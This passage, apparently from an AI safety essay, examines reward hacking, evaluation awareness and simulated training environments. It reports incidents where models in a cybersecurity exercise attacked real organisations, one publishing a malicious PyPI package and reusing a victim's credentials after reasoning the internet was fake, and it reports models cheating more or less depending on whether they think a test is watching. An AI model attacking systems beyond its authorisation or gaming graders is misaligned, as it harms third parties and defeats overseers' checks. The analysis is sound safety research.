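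*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about internal states. Its theory describes when training tasks favour states that track the world. It identifies reward hacking as one way this can fail, because training may then improve a stand-in for the goal while making the model worse at its intended task. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of reference, the states such training keeps could have the function of tracking the grader.

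### Taking reality for a test

An agent trained in artificial environments may also carry habits it learned there into the real world. There were real cases of this in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they attacked real organisations.

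Claude Mythos 5 carried out the most elaborate attack. It found instructions telling the fictional company's employees to install a software package that didn't exist, and decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Registering required an email address, so it tried to get a phone number to sign up for one, and even looked for ways to pay for the number, before finding an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

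Early on, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged them.

Anthropic's July report treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure in which the models had acted on a false belief, but Anthropic withdrew much of that interpretation in a later assessment. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the attack and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of the model the results of its commands, one at a time. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been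 during the attack. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the evidence, and Anthropic now attributes the model's conclusions to biased reasoning in favour of continuing the task, along with recklessness.

An internal research model tested whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped the attack, which the first report described as encouraging. But when Anthropic reran the situation, the model continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped by luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

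The evidence is mixed on whether training in simulations caused all of this. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs, but they did not become more common as training went on. It also looked for a single root cause but did not find one.

Some suspicion that a setting is artificial is also reasonable. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 such exercises a model has encountered were simulated, and that it now finds three independent clues, each five times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Together the clues multiply the odds that the setting is real by 125, but the odds are still about eight to one that it is a simulation. The remaining 11% chance of attacking a real company ought to be more than enough reason to stop, so a model that continues is acting recklessly even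 if its estimate is sensible.

Beliefs about tests affect behaviour in less dramatic settings too. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. In each test, the agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas the usual fear is that models will behave well only when someone is checking.

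Telling a model the purpose of the evaluation substantially raised its success rate when the stated purpose was correct and lowered it when the purpose was incorrect, while telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. The models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. These results are consistent with reward-seeking, since the models' behaviour depended on what they thought was being measured, but they don't prove it, because a correct statement of the purpose also gives an honest agent useful information about the task.

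One newer model does seem to behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results don't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's, because they come from a couple of days' work on one rather obvious trap and the added line also gives the model a hint about what is being measured.

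In Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos 5.2's belief that it was being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how the choices changed. A model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test poses a different problem from one that becomes less careful.

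### Would more realistic environments help?

If models behave differently when they notice that a setting is artificial, the obvious remedy is to make environments more realistic. This should improve transfer, for the reasons that apply to copied websites, but it could also make it harder for a model to tell when it has left the simulator. Cybersecurity exercises already include so many realistic details that, as Anthropic notes, a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one. In the example with three clues, if better simulators make each clue only one and a half times as likely on the real internet as in the simulator, the chance that the target is real, given what the model can see, falls from 11% to 0.3%.

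Realism helps most if the environments also reward caution. A model that can't distinguish a simulated company from a real one will apply whatever it learned in training to both, whether that was to check that it is authorised to attack or that it may attack anything it can reach. Consistent with this, Anthropic found that adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not included.

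Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the PyPI exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models always said first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for the real internet.

### The case for optimism

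The results on reward hacking concern graders that a model can satisfy without doing the work. Real outcomes are harder to fake, since an agent can make a program exit before its tests run but can't get a passenger onto a flight by displaying a confirmation page. Rewards based on real outcomes still need measurements that are hard to fool. In Byrnes's example, a step tracker attached to a paint shaker counts steps that nobody took. But a measurement doesn't have to be perfect to stop an exploit from spreading.

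In the example of the faulty programs, suppose that an audit catches a share *c* of the exploits and gives them no reward. The exploit then earns 0.95(1 − *c*) on average, and it loses ground to honest work once

$$0.95(1-c)<0.40,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c>58\%$$

An audit that misses four exploits in ten would therefore be good enough at the start of training. As the model becomes better at honest work, the share of exploits the audit must catch falls further. This calculation depends on the model not finding a new exploit that the audit misses, which is a large assumption for a capable model.

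Training can also correct false beliefs, as it did when Carta and colleagues swapped the commands for turning left and right. It might likewise correct a more complicated false belief, such as a model's belief that a real system is simulated, if the environment penalises the resulting mistakes.

Good behaviour may spread beyond what was trained, just as cheating in one environment can make a model worse in many others. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to strengthen a set of beneficial traits and reports broad improvements in alignment beyond those traits. But a grader also scores good behaviour, and the late version of o3 would have looked honest if it believed that the grader wanted honesty. OpenAI's result would be more convincing if the improvement persisted when the model's beliefs about the grader changed.

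### An experiment to separate the two accounts

A reward-seeking model may contain a lot of knowledge about the world, because it often needs that knowledge to score well with the grader. The two accounts therefore differ on what the model uses its knowledge for, and researchers can't tell from a higher success rate which account is right. They could find out by combining copied websites with Højmark and colleagues' method.

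The researchers would train copies of one model to book window seats on imitation airline sites where seat F is usually by the window. Some copies would have a grader that checks the site's booking records and the seat's actual position. Others would have a flawed grader that reads only the confirmation page, which an agent could open without completing the booking. After training, the researchers would change either the site or, using invented documents, the model's beliefs, and would give no further reward.

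| Change after training | Model that learned a routine | Model that tries to do the task | Model that seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat F is now in the middle | Books F | Books a window seat | Books a window seat if it believes the grader checks |
| Documents say graders prefer aisle seats, but the user asks for a window | Books F | Books a window seat | Books an aisle seat |
| Documents say nobody will grade the booking | Books F | Books a window seat | May do careless work |

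As in the original method, another copy of the model would be trained on documents with the grader's preference reversed, to rule out that the model books aisle seats only because its documents mention them so often.

The researchers should also train some copies on ten sites and others on a thousand, giving every copy the same number of updates. Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction implies that the copies trained on a thousand sites will respond more to beliefs about the grader. If that happens only with the flawed grader, developers can keep the benefits of variety by improving their graders. If it also happens when the grader checks the records, better graders won't be enough, because the same variety that helps an agent cope with unfamiliar websites will also make it respond more to beliefs about its grader.
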